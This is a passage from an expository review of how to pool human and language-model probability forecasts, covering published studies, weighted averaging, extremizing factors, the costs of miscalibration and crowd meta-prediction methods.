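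Spiro tested whether Metaculus's human forecasters had picked up the language models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after February 1, 2023, to see whether it had moved toward the three models' forecasts.

The community's forecast had moved toward the models', with a correlation of 0.20, but people and models could both have been approaching the truth as news came in. After allowing for the community's movement toward the eventual outcome, the remaining effect of the models was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). If the models' forecast was 30 points above the community's, this effect would shift the community's forecast 0.7 points toward the models', with a plausible range from 0.8 points away to 2.2 points toward it. Spiro calculates that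 the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimate.

The timing is a bigger limitation because the second reading came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people used it routinely. The models tested came later, so nobody could have consulted them. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models (the community's Brier score was 0.084), so they had little reason to defer to them. The result is almost no evidence about copying in 2026, when the best systems forecast about as well as top human forecasters.

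Spiro's last comparison suggests that some of the overlap predates ChatGPT. Spiro calculated how much people and models overestimated the chance of "yes" in each of five subject areas. On questions that resolved before November 2022, the people's and models' overestimates had a correlation of 0.87, and both were largest in technology, at 25 percentage points. On later questions, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro interprets this to mean that the models learned existing human biases from their training text.

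That is plausible, but with only five subject areas, and only 16 questions behind the technology figure for people, chance could easily produce the apparent reversal. Part of the early match may also arise because both biases are calculated from the same outcomes. If unusually few of the technology events happened, everybody's forecasts on them would look too high. If the bias is real, it is the most dangerous kind of overlap for a mixed crowd. When people and models both forecast 70% for events that happen 45% of the time, their forecasts would appear to confirm each other, and extremizing by 1.73 would raise the pooled forecast to 81%.

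## Studies that combine human and machine forecasts

Another way to find out whether people and language models complement each other is to pool their forecasts and see whether the result beats the better side alone. Most studies that do this use a weighted average. If the machine has a weight of w and the people have the rest, then

mix's Brier score = (1 − w) × people's score + w × machine's score − w(1 − w) × average squared gap

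where the gap is the difference between the two forecasts on the same question. If both sides score 0.15 and typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average squared gap is 0.04, and an equal mix scores 0.14.

Some weighted average of the human and machine forecasts will score better than the more accurate of the two whenever the mean squared difference between the forecasts is larger than the difference between their scores. A machine that scores 0.03 worse than the people can therefore still help if its forecasts typically differ from theirs by more than about 17 percentage points. When the two are equally accurate, beating both is an easy test to pass, because averaging improves the score whenever the forecasts differ, even if the differences are only random noise.

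### A crowd and an early language-model system

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searched for news, summarized the articles, made six forecasts with two versions of GPT-4, and combined them with a trimmed mean, which gives less influence to the most extreme forecasts. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites and prediction markets, and compared its forecasts with the crowd forecast on each site. They also averaged the system's forecast with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight.

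| Questions | Crowd | System | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.240 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| Early forecasts only | 0.162 | 0.186 | 0.159 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 0.247 | 0.240 | 0.237 |

The mix had the best score in every row. Overall, it beat the crowd by 0.003. The standard error of that difference is probably closer to 0.001 than to the 0.002 to 0.003 that Halawi and colleagues give for the individual scores, because the mix is mostly the crowd's own forecast and the two scores rise and fall together.

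Judging by the scores, the system and the crowd typically differed by about 24 points, and the best weight for the system was about 23%, close to the 20% it received. On questions where the crowd was undecided, however, the best weight was about half, and an equal average would have scored about 0.229 instead of 0.233. The crowd did better overall because of the questions on which it was fairly sure. The system rarely gave very low probabilities, which Halawi and colleagues tentatively attribute to safety training. A single weight for all questions therefore gave the system too little influence where it was as good as the crowd and too much where its forecasts were too cautious.

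Part of the system's contribution seems to have come from news. Without the fine-tuned model, the mix scored 0.148. Without both the fine-tuned model and news, it scored 0.150, no better than the crowd alone. These differences are small, and the models are now mostly of historical interest, but the differences fit the theory that a model without recent information adds little to the forecasts of a crowd that follows the news.

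### Averaging forecasts or asking a model to revise

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* contains two studies, both based on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that began in October 2023. The first compared twelve language models with 925 human forecasters. The models' median scored 0.20 and the people's 0.19, a difference chance could easily produce.

That study compared the two crowds without pooling them. Its evidence that they were equally accurate is weak. With so few questions, it could rule out only differences larger than 0.081, which is more than the 0.06 by which the human crowd beat a constant forecast of 50%.

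In the second study, described earlier, GPT-4 and Claude 2 revised their forecasts after seeing the human crowd's median. The researchers compared the revised forecasts with a plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median.

| Model | First forecast | Revised forecast | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The plain average's lead over the revised forecasts is statistically significant in the paper's tests, but those tests count three runs on each question as separate observations, which overstates the certainty.

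The table lacks a score for the human median alone. The researchers collected this median later than the first study's, and forecasters had more information by then, so the first study's score of 0.19 doesn't apply. Given the published scores, the human median could have scored as low as about 0.10, which would have beaten both averages. The experiment is therefore evidence that averaging works better than asking these models to revise their forecasts, but it doesn't establish that either method beat the human median.

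The models also narrowed their initial ranges when the human median fell within them, GPT-4 from about 18 points to 14 and Claude 2 from 12 to 8. The extra certainty makes sense only if the crowd had evidence the models lacked.

### Adding a market price

Alur and colleagues combined prediction market prices with forecasts from the AIA Forecaster, which already extremizes its forecasts. They chose the nonnegative weights, summing to one, that gave the best Brier score. They scored the combination on each question using weights fitted to all the other questions.

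| Questions | Machine | Market | Machine's weight (95% interval) | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 33% (12% to 47%) | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench's market set | 0.075 | 0.097 | 87% (42% to 100%) | 0.079 |

The first row is the best evidence that a language-model system can improve a strong human forecast. The system was clearly worse than the market, but a combination that gave it a third of the weight scored about 0.005 better than the market alone. The scores and weights imply that the two forecasts typically differed by 21 points, so the system can't simply have been copying the market price.

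The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide somewhat weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. The standard error of the improvement is roughly between 0.001 and 0.003, depending on how similar the five samples from each market are. The interval for the machine's weight is also too narrow if it was calculated as though the five dates were unrelated questions.

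In the second row, the mix scored 0.004 worse than the machine alone because its weight was estimated from only 75 other questions. That estimate was uncertain, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The loss does not show that the market's information was useless or harmful. A weight of 100% on the machine was always allowed, so the best mix could not have scored worse than the machine on the questions used to fit it.

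The machine forecasts in the mix also probably used the market price already. On these 76 questions the machine scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, and the table gives its score as 0.075. If the forecasts did use the price, the mix counted it twice. A fairer test would have combined the market with the forecasts made without the price, but Alur and colleagues don't report one.

In their results, the machine scored 0.075 when given the market price, better than the 0.085 it scored without the price and the market's own 0.097. This may mean that newer models are better than GPT-4 and Claude 2 were at using a human forecast. But a plain average of the market's forecasts and those the machine made without the price would have scored just as well if the two typically differed by about 25 percentage points, so it remains unclear whether letting the model combine the forecasts is better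 than averaging them.

### When the better side knows everything the other knows

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found no benefit from combining human and machine forecasts in a 2025 tournament. The tournament used 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models compared every pair and predicted which project would raise more. The human forecasters were 346 managers, who each compared a few pairs, and three investors with MBAs, who ranked all the projects.

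The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking. The best person, one of the investors, reached 0.45. When the researchers put the two sets of scores on the same scale and averaged them, the correlation was 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. A pool of all the people and models also did worse than Gemini.

The obvious objection is that an equal average gives the investor too much weight. But a better weight would hardly have helped. The three correlations imply that the investor's ranking had a correlation of about 0.58 with Gemini's. Somebody whose ranking was related to the outcome only through what Gemini also knew would then have a correlation of 0.74 × 0.58, or 0.43, with the final ranking. The investor's 0.45 is almost the same, so even the ideal weights would have left the combined correlation at about 0.74. (This treats rank correlations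 as ordinary ones and rests on 30 projects, so it is only approximate.)

This result is unsurprising because everyone judged the projects from the same standardized summaries, so the investors could contribute experience but no evidence of their own. In a forecasting tournament, by contrast, people can look for information the models haven't found. Csaszar and colleagues note that people and machines might also do better if they worked together during the evaluation instead of having their answers combined afterwards.

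### Which models and which weights

The choice of models can determine whether a mixture of people and models beats the alternatives. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, studied this with news headlines instead of forecasts. Half the headlines were genuine, and the other half had two social groups swapped, for example changing "men more likely than women" to "women more likely than men". People and 18 language models rated how likely each headline was to be real. The published accuracies imply a total of 240 headlines.

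The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight. The "top models" are those that scored highest on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the other groups use randomly chosen models. The learned weights come from headlines not used for scoring.

| Rule | People | Random models | People and random models | Top models | People and top models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 61.1% | 65.2% | 64.1% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
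| One learned weight per member | 67.1% | 70.3% | 70.4% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| Learned weights that vary by topic | 74.9% | 70.1% | 77.7% | 75.2% | 81.3% |

Under simple averaging, adding people to randomly chosen models lowered accuracy slightly, while adding them to the top models raised it by 2.4 points, or about six headlines. The paper concludes that mixed groups did better under both simple and weighted averaging, but this is true only for the top models.

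Weights that vary by topic gave mixed groups a clearer advantage. The people in these groups were individually much less accurate than the models, but their mistakes varied more from person to person than the models' did from model to model. Abels and Lenaerts measured the overlap with a statistic that is 0 when two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they coincide as far as possible. It averaged 0.86 between models and 0.39 between people. Learned weights can use that variety by favoring the people who are good at a particular topic, but they require a record of each person's earlier answers. Many forecasting crowds don't have one because members come and go.

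Neither the headline study nor the Kickstarter tournament could have detected a benefit from extremizing. Multiplying log odds by a positive factor doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't affect rank correlation. It also keeps every forecast on the same side of 50%, so accuracy stays the same.

### People and algorithms in one market

A market in which both people and machines trade can combine their forecasts without anyone choosing weights. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method in 2023 for 30 published findings that other scientists had tried to replicate. The human traders were 97 researchers, and the machine traders were simple algorithms, not language models, trained on 402 earlier replication attempts.

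Fifteen of the findings also had separate markets for people and for algorithms. Across those 15, the final prices missed the outcome by an average of 0.443 in the human markets, 0.453 in the mixed markets and 0.484 in the algorithms' markets. The human markets' advantage over the mixed markets was much larger in psychology, where their errors were 0.378 and 0.523 respectively. The paper nevertheless concludes that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed both alternatives.

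Average error isn't a proper score, since it rewards exaggeration. The published prices give Brier scores of 0.244 for the people, 0.258 for the mixed markets and 0.262 for the algorithms, so only the people beat a constant forecast of 50%. A plain average of the human and algorithmic prices would have scored 0.239. Fifteen questions are far too few to rank methods this close together, and they provide no evidence that trading in the same market combined human and algorithmic forecasts better than averaging their separate prices.

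### Forecasting with an assistant

In a randomized experiment described in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, people made forecasts with the help of a language model. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) reports that the forecasters' accuracy improved by 23% and that their forecasts did not become less diverse. According to Xu and colleagues, accuracy improved even when the researchers instructed the assistant to be overconfident, and the experiment doesn't show why.

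Forecasting with an assistant differs from taking a weighted average, where the researcher has both the crowd's forecast and the model's and chooses the weights. Each person using an assistant decides how far to follow the model, and the researcher sees only the final forecast. The improvement might come from the model's information, or from people spending more time on the question and considering more arguments. The success of the overconfident assistant makes the second explanation more plausible, but doesn't prove it.

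The difference matters for extremizing because an assisted crowd's forecast already includes some of the model's forecast. Adding the model's forecast as a separate member would count it twice. A similar thing happened when the market price was added to the forecast of a machine that had already seen that price.

A smaller study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), had a less encouraging result. It analyzed individual forecasts from 77 people who worked in teams of three. Each team answered ten of 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Of the 77 people, 42 had access to a language model, and Ming later sorted them into three groups by how they had used it.

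| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

On average, the 42 people with a model scored about 0.136, only a little better than people without one and much worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned with the model did very well, though slightly worse than the market. They also scored much higher on measures of curiosity and intellectual humility, so their accuracy may not have come from how they used the model. Ming presents the study as a pilot and plans a larger one. The groups were small, were formed after the experiment, and were drawn from teams whose members talked to each other, so the 0.038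 justifies running the larger study but not yet copying the method.

### The test nobody has run

A weighted average of the human and machine forecasts, with weights that add up to one, always lies between the two. If both are 70%, the average is also 70%, whatever the weights. Halawi and colleagues and Alur and colleagues found improvements with this kind of average, but because it can't extremize, their results don't show whether agreement between people and machines justifies extra confidence.

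To find out, the weights have to be free:

pooled log odds = u × people's log odds + v × machine's log odds

When the two sides agree, this multiplies their log odds by u + v, so the sum of the weights is the extremizing factor d. (If the baseline isn't 50%, the log odds should be measured from the baseline.)

When the weights on the crowd's and machine's forecasts must sum to one, a correction for overconfidence can look like a benefit of combining their information. If a crowd's forecasts are too extreme, averaging them with a machine forecast that is always 50% will improve them, although that forecast contains no information. This probably didn't happen in Halawi and colleagues' study, which found the crowd well calibrated.

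No published study appears to have fitted d to a crowd of people and language models. Peng and colleagues used suitable weights, constrained only to be nonnegative, but their pools contained only models. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, SAGE adjusted only its human average.

The published scores do allow a rough guess. If both sides are calibrated, the variance proof gives the best linear factor for a weighted average as

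linear factor = 1 + w(1 − w) × average squared gap / variance of the mix

For Halawi and colleagues' 914 questions and the AIA Forecaster's 1,610, the extremizing factor comes to about 1.1, assuming that between a third and half of the events happened. A mixed forecast of 70% would become 72%, and the Brier score would improve by about 0.001. This calculation also assumes that the forecasts being combined are calibrated, which could easily be wrong. The AIA Forecaster had already multiplied its log odds by 1.73, which may have been too much or too little, and market prices can have errors too.

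The 30 mixed markets on scientific replications can be used to estimate an extremizing factor, although their machine traders weren't language models. Multiplying each final price's distance from 50% by 0.55 would have given the best Brier score, which means the prices should have been anti-extremized, or moved toward 50%. But the factor's standard error is about 0.43, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.4, and 30 questions are too few to show whether a crowd needs extremizing or anti-extremizing.

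Larger data sets could show whether the extremizing factor differs from 1. With 914 questions like those of Halawi and colleagues, the factor's standard error would be about 0.05, small enough to tell 1.2 from 1 but barely small enough to tell 1.1 from 1. Researchers who still have both sets of forecasts would only need to rerun the regression without forcing the weights to add up to one.

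## Choosing an extremizing factor for a mixed crowd and the cost of getting it wrong

Until someone runs that regression, anyone who manages a mixed crowd has to choose an extremizing factor based on little evidence. They can start by considering how much harm a wrong factor would do, because extremizing too much and extremizing too little aren't always equally harmful.

### What a wrong factor costs

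A factor of 1.73 raises a pooled forecast of 80% to 92%, and one of 95% to 99.4%. The second change cuts the implied chance that the event doesn't happen from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 164. Someone who trusts the extremized forecast would pay 98 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, expecting to gain 1.4 cents. If the correct probability was 95%, they would lose 3 cents on average.

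The table gives the expected damage to the score from two mistakes. "Needless" means the aggregator extremized a pool that was already right. "Missed" means the aggregator did not extremize a pool that needed a factor of 1.73.

| Pool | After d = 1.73 | Brier cost, either mistake | Log cost, needless | Log cost, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.2% | 0.0126 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| 80% | 91.7% | 0.0136 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
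| 95% | 99.4% | 0.0019 | 0.062 | 0.032 |
| 99% | 99.96% | 0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

Using the wrong forecast raises the expected Brier score by the squared distance between that forecast and the right one, so needless extremizing and missed extremizing carry the same penalty. This penalty is tiny near 0% and 100%. Needless extremizing at 95% carries a seventh of the Brier penalty it does at 80%, but nearly the same log score penalty. An aggregator who tunes the factor on Brier scores will therefore hardly notice if it badly damages the most confident forecasts. Under the log score, the penalty for needless extremizing is about twice the penalty for missed extremizing at 95%, and nearly three times at 99%.

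For someone who thinks that 1 and 1.73 are equally likely to be the right factor, the best forecast under both scores is the average of the probabilities those two factors give. If the pooled forecast is 80%, the average is 86%, which corresponds to a factor of 1.30. If it is 95%, the average is 97.2%, which corresponds to a factor of only 1.20. Doubt about the factor is therefore a reason to use a smaller one, especially when the pooled forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

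Small errors in the extremizing factor do little harm. Needlessly applying a factor of 1.2 to a pool of 80% worsens the expected log score by 0.006, about a tenth as much as a factor of 1.73 would.

### Ten people and ninety runs

The extremizing factor matters less than what goes into the pool. Suppose ten people forecast 60% and ninety runs of one language model forecast 80%. The log-odds mean of all hundred forecasts is 78%, and a factor of 1.73 raises it to 90%. If the aggregator pools the people and the runs separately, then averages the two results in log-odds, the forecast is 71%, or 82.5% after applying the same factor.

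The flat pool treats the ninety runs as ninety opinions. Another eight hundred runs would push it to almost exactly 80% without adding any evidence, while the grouped pool would stay at 71%. Extremizing then magnifies the error. If 71% is right, the loss from forecasting 90% is 0.037 by the Brier score and 0.146 by the log score, more than twice the largest loss in the table.

Equal weight for the two groups is only a starting point, and a good record for either group would justify giving it more. That weight should depend on the record, not on how many times someone ran the model. Aitchison and colleagues similarly argue that, among models alone, a second forecast from the same model adds only a fraction of the information in a forecast from an equally skilled model that reasons differently.

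Deciding what counts as a group takes some judgment. Peng and colleagues sorted 313 model configurations on ForecastBench into 91 families and kept one configuration from each. Versions of GPT-5 with different prompts went into one family, while GPT-5-Mini got its own. This removes the obvious copies, but models with different brand names can still overlap. Aitchison and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could nearly replace each other in a team. Putting all the language models in one group is safer unless their forecasts, measured from the baseline, clearly differ. People who all consult the same assistant may also need their own group.

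If there is enough data, the aggregator should also recalibrate each group before combining the two. Turner et al. got their best results with this order when working with individual judgments.

### Choosing a baseline and a first guess

After pooling the people's forecasts and the language models' forecasts separately, the aggregator needs a baseline. For a repeated event this is the historical frequency, and for a one-off it is a matter of judgment. A default of 50% is a poor choice if most questions of that kind resolve as no.

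The next quantities to estimate are the calibration slope b and the correlation r between the two pools, because extremizing their average helps only if b is above (1 + r)/2. The correlation is easier to estimate because it doesn't require outcomes, so an aggregator can measure it as soon as both groups have answered a batch of open questions. With 200 questions and a correlation of 0.8, its standard error is about 0.025, and the factor for two calibrated pools is roughly 1.10 to 1.13.

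The slope, b, is much harder to estimate because it depends on how the questions resolve. If forecasts are typically 20 percentage points from a baseline of 50%, the standard error of b after 60 resolved questions is about 0.3. That is too large to distinguish a slope of 0.8, which calls for anti-extremizing at this correlation, from a slope of 1.1, which calls for a factor of about 1.2. Someone running a new mixed crowd can therefore learn quickly that its two halves agree, but will need far longer to learn whether they are overconfident.

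### Fitting the factor to past questions

With a longer record, the aggregator can skip b and r and use the regression that Powell and colleagues recommend, which finds the baseline as well as the factor. In log odds, it is

log odds of the event = a + d × log odds of the pool

and the baseline's log odds are a/(1 − d). If the fitted intercept a is 0.25 and the factor d is 1.3, the baseline's log odds are −0.83, or about 30%. The estimate of the baseline becomes useless when d is close to 1. With the same intercept and a factor of 1.05, it would be 0.7%. The fitted line may still forecast well, but nobody should read that 0.7% as what the crowd believed at the start.

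A further result from Peng and colleagues suggests that leaving out the intercept is risky. They fitted weights for pairs of language models and compared each pair's calibration error with that of the best single model in its group. Weights fitted on log odds, with no intercept, matched or beat that model for 26% of pairs, no better than the 28% for a plain log-odds mean. Weights fitted on probabilities did so for 69%. The missing intercept is a likely reason, because without one, weights on log odds can't correct a general tendency to forecast yes too often. Peng and colleagues chose all the weights to minimize the Brier score, so the differences in calibration were a side effect and not a direct test of intercepts.

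A single factor probably won't suit every subject either. In Peng and colleagues' comparison groups, the best model's Brier score was between 0.075 and 0.111 on politics and between 0.210 and 0.247 on finance. Finance forecasts with scores so close to 0.25 contain little information to amplify, and a factor fitted mainly to politics could make them substantially less accurate.

For a mixed crowd, the regression can weight the people and the models separately. Giving every model its own weight requires much more data. Douven fitted fifteen weights to 160 questions, or about eleven questions per weight.

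Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so someone has to decide how to handle them before averaging log odds and extremizing. Powell and colleagues report that people typically replace them with 1% and 99%, but Powell and colleagues know of no principled way to choose those numbers. The choice can matter. If nine people say 70% and one says 100%, the log-odds mean is 77% when the certain forecast is replaced with 99%, and 81% when it is replaced with 99.9%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 raises these to 89% and 93%. Powell and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the probabilities first, which gives 73% in this example, and converting only the average to log odds.

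### How many questions it takes

Suppose the pool says 70% on every question and the right factor is 1.73, so the events happen 81.2% of the time. Extremizing improves the Brier score by 0.055 when an event happens and worsens it by 0.170 when it doesn't. The average gain is 0.0126 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.088. Dividing the average gain by its standard error gives the usual test statistic z:

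z = 0.0126 × √n / 0.088

The expected z reaches 2, roughly the conventional threshold for significance, at about 190 independent questions. Even then, the aggregator has only about an even chance of passing the test, because the actual z is about as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. An 80% chance requires about 380 questions.

About 50 questions are enough to expect a z of 2 for the simpler claim that the pool is too cautious, meaning that events happen more than 70% of the time. Showing that a factor of 1.73 beats 1 takes more questions, because the frequency has to be clearly above 76%, where the two forecasts score equally well. With fewer questions, an aggregator may know that some extremizing is right but not that a factor of 1.73 is.

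Smaller factors are harder to confirm. If the right factor is 1.2, a pooled forecast of 70% should become 73.4%, and by the same calculation, confirming it takes about 2,600 questions. The factor for existing mixes of people and language models was roughly estimated at 1.1, so most crowds will never have enough data to confirm the factor they probably need. But a factor that is hard to distinguish from 1 also makes little difference to the score.

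These numbers assume independent questions. If an aggregator samples each market on five dates, and the score differences on those dates have a correlation of 0.5, the five forecasts count as only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent questions. Matching 190 independent questions would then take 570 forecasts. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had 63 yes-or-no questions that both the professionals and the bots answered, so collecting 190 would take about three such seasons, and by then many of the bots would be running on different models.

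An aggregator with a short record can shrink the fitted factor toward 1. Suppose, as an illustration, that the right factor for other crowds has usually been within about 0.3 of 1, and a regression on this crowd's questions gives 1.73. If the record has 63 questions with pooled forecasts near 70%, the standard error of that factor is about 0.38, and weighting the two sources by their precision gives 1.28. With 190 questions, the standard error falls to 0.22 and the result rises to 1.48. Any reasonable figure in place of 0.3 would still pull a factor fitted to 63 questions well below 1.73.

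### Testing, limiting and refitting

The test questions should come later than the questions used for fitting. Peng and colleagues split their questions at random, so both halves can contain events from the same weeks. Douven was stricter, fitting on 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and testing on 94 that resolved afterwards. But some of the models could have seen the answers to the earlier questions in training. Douven treats this as a disadvantage for the fitted rules, since they learned from error patterns that don't hold on new questions. This exposure could also make a fitted extremizing factor too high.

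The comparison must always include d = 1 and should use average scores. Counting the questions on which each version did better is misleading, because extremizing improves the score slightly on most questions and worsens it greatly on a few. Counting can also hide an improvement. Douven's fitted regression clearly improved the average score but did better on only about half the questions, so a test that counted questions gave a p-value of 0.84, while a test of the average improvement gave 0.002.

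A factor fitted to other data needs the same test. The AIA Forecaster's correction kept only a little over half of its benefit when its parameters came from a different data set.

A cap on the final forecast protects against the largest losses. Suppose the cap is 98%. If a pooled forecast of 95% was right and extremizing would have raised it to 99.4%, the cap reduces the expected excess log loss from 0.062 to 0.016. If 99.4% was right, the cap adds 0.007. The cap is therefore worth having unless the aggregator is at least 87% sure that the extremized forecast is the right one.

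Aitchison and colleagues used a much tighter limit, clipping every combined forecast to between 5% and 95% to keep the log score finite. With an extremizing factor of 1.73, that limit would turn every pooled forecast above about 85% into 95%. This may be sensible for a hundred questions about politics, but it would discard information on questions with long historical records, such as whether a swimming record that has stood for 14 years will last another month.

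Past results are rarely enough to show where the cap should be. If sixty events in a row happen after pooled forecasts of 95%, that is some evidence that 95% was too low, since the chance of such a run would be under 5% if the forecasts were right. But the chance would be 30% if the true probability were 98% and 69% if it were 99.4%, so the run isn't enough to tell which of those two is right.

The factor also needs refitting whenever the machine forecasters change. A new search tool, access to market prices or additional calibration training can change the right factor as much as a new model can. The AIA Forecaster's best factor in hindsight was 2.27, while a newer system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro needed no overall correction on questions from the same benchmark.

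Waiting for another 190 outcomes isn't practical, but the aggregator can run the old and new models side by side on open questions. If pooled forecasts that include the new model are typically 1.2 times as far from the baseline in log odds, dividing an old factor of 1.3 by 1.2 gives 1.08 and keeps the final forecasts about as extreme as before. This is a stopgap until enough questions resolve to re-estimate the factor. The new model's forecasts may be more extreme because they draw on more information, in which case the reduced factor is too cautious.

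### Asking forecasters what others will say

A crowd answering a single question may have no track record. For such cases, Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for their own estimate and their guess at the average estimate of everyone else. People who have only the shared evidence expect others to agree with them, while people who also have private evidence know that others may lack it, so their guess at the average stays closer than their own estimate to what the shared evidence supports.

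Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose people are estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Everyone sees some of the same flips, and these suggest 40%. A share of the crowd also sees private flips, a different set for each person. Let k be that share multiplied by the weight those people give to their private flips. In a large crowd the private flips average out to the truth, so

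average estimate − 40% = k × (truth − 40%)

average guess about others − 40% = k² × (truth − 40%)

k appears twice in the guess because someone whose own flips moved them toward the truth expects the rest of the crowd to have moved only k times as far. If the truth is 60% and k is 0.5, the average estimate is 50% and the average guess is 45%. Adding more people doesn't change either number, since they would all have seen the shared flips.

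The 5-point gap shows that the private evidence supports a higher probability. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" adds the gap to the average once, giving 55%. Rilling's "neutral pivot" adds it twice, giving 60%. Neither method requires knowing the 40% baseline.

Pivoting is a form of extremizing, as Peker and Wilkening (2024) point out in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*. The two equations imply that the minimal pivot multiplies the average's distance from the shared baseline by 2 − k and the neutral pivot multiplies it by 3 − 2k, whereas the correct linear factor is 1/k.

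| k | Right factor | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Rilling proves that for a large crowd, adding up to twice the gap never gives a larger expected squared error than the plain average, whatever k is. Adding more than twice the gap can give a larger error.

In data from twelve experiments, the neutral pivot always had a smaller error than the plain average, and it had the smallest error of all the methods in eight. Most of the experiments used coins, trivia, calorie counts or grocery prices. The only forecasts of future events were for college basketball games, where the gains were small. The root-mean-square error fell from 0.434 to 0.431 on 96 games from the round of 64, but from 0.385 to 0.308 on one set of 100 trivia questions. In their own coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that the minimal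 pivot helped most when the coin's true rate was near 50% and less near 0% or 100%.

### Estimating the baseline from the guesses

Peker and Wilkening use the same two answers to find the baseline itself. They fit a straight line that predicts people's guesses about others from their own forecasts. Someone with no private evidence gives the same number for both, so the baseline is the point on the line where the two are equal. If the line is

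guess about others = 0.35 + 0.5 × own forecast

that point is 0.35/(1 − 0.5), or 70%. Now suppose the average forecast is 60%. Extremizing from 50% with a factor of 2.5, the lower of the two factors that Peker and Wilkening focus on, raises it to 73%. Extremizing from 70% lowers it to 44%, because the private evidence must have pointed down.

Extremizing from 50% moved the average forecast in the right direction on 624 of 908 tasks, and extremizing from the estimated baseline did so on 701. Most of the tasks were true-or-false science statements. Others asked whether a state's largest city is its capital, which people tend to believe when they don't know. For 263 false statements, the average crowd member thought the statement more likely true than false, and extremizing from the baseline moved the average in the right direction on 223 of them. But it also moved the average in the wrong direction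 on 146 of 415 true statements.

With a factor of 2.5, extremizing from the estimated baseline improved the Brier score by an average of 0.056 compared with extremizing from 50%. The improvement was significant for the science statements and the state capitals, but the two methods performed about equally well on art prices and American football trivia. All these questions already had answers that a well-informed person could know, and people leaned toward "true" in all four sets. A single intercept fitted to past questions might have captured part of the gain without asking people for a second number.

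Peker and Wilkening leave the factor for the user to choose. Their equations imply that users could also calculate it from the line, since the right linear factor is 1 divided by the slope, or 2 in this example. That estimate would be unreliable in practice, because random error in people's own forecasts flattens the line and makes the implied factor too large, while people who assume that everyone thinks as they do make it too small.

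People's guesses about others' forecasts can also identify individual experts. The method in Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, gives more weight to people whose own forecast differs from what they expect others to say, on the theory that they know something unusual, but it would give the same extra weight to a reckless contrarian.

### An attempt with language models

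*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to language models without asking the models to guess anything. It replaces people's guesses with data on how often each model gives each possible answer when another model gives a particular one. These frequencies can be measured by asking the models many questions, without needing to know which answers are correct.

The best-known rule of this kind, "surprisingly popular", chooses the answer that is more common than predicted. It works for people when an informed minority knows that the majority is wrong. With language models, it did worse than a simple majority vote. Ai and colleagues illustrate why with four imaginary models, two that are always right and two that answer at random. When the random models give the same wrong answer, the vote is tied at two each. The rule then chooses the wrong answer because agreement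 between the random models is more surprising than agreement between the reliable ones.

Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the rule, and also used how often the models agreed to estimate each model's accuracy and weight its vote. With four strong models, their best method was more accurate than majority voting, raising accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on a set of preference judgments, from 89.3% to 90.4% on a general-knowledge test, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health program.

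The main theory assumes that models' errors are independent given the right answer. When models share errors, their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. On 13,886 general-knowledge questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer, majority voting was right 17% of the time and the best new method 25%. The methods also choose answers instead of giving probabilities, so they don't provide an extremizing factor.

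A closer equivalent for a mixed crowd would be to have the people predict the machines' forecasts and the machines predict the people's. If ten people forecast 60% and expect the machines to do the same, but the machines forecast 80%, the difference suggests that the machines are using something the people didn't know about. That could be a news report the people missed or an error that all ninety runs share, and you can tell which only from a record of past questions.
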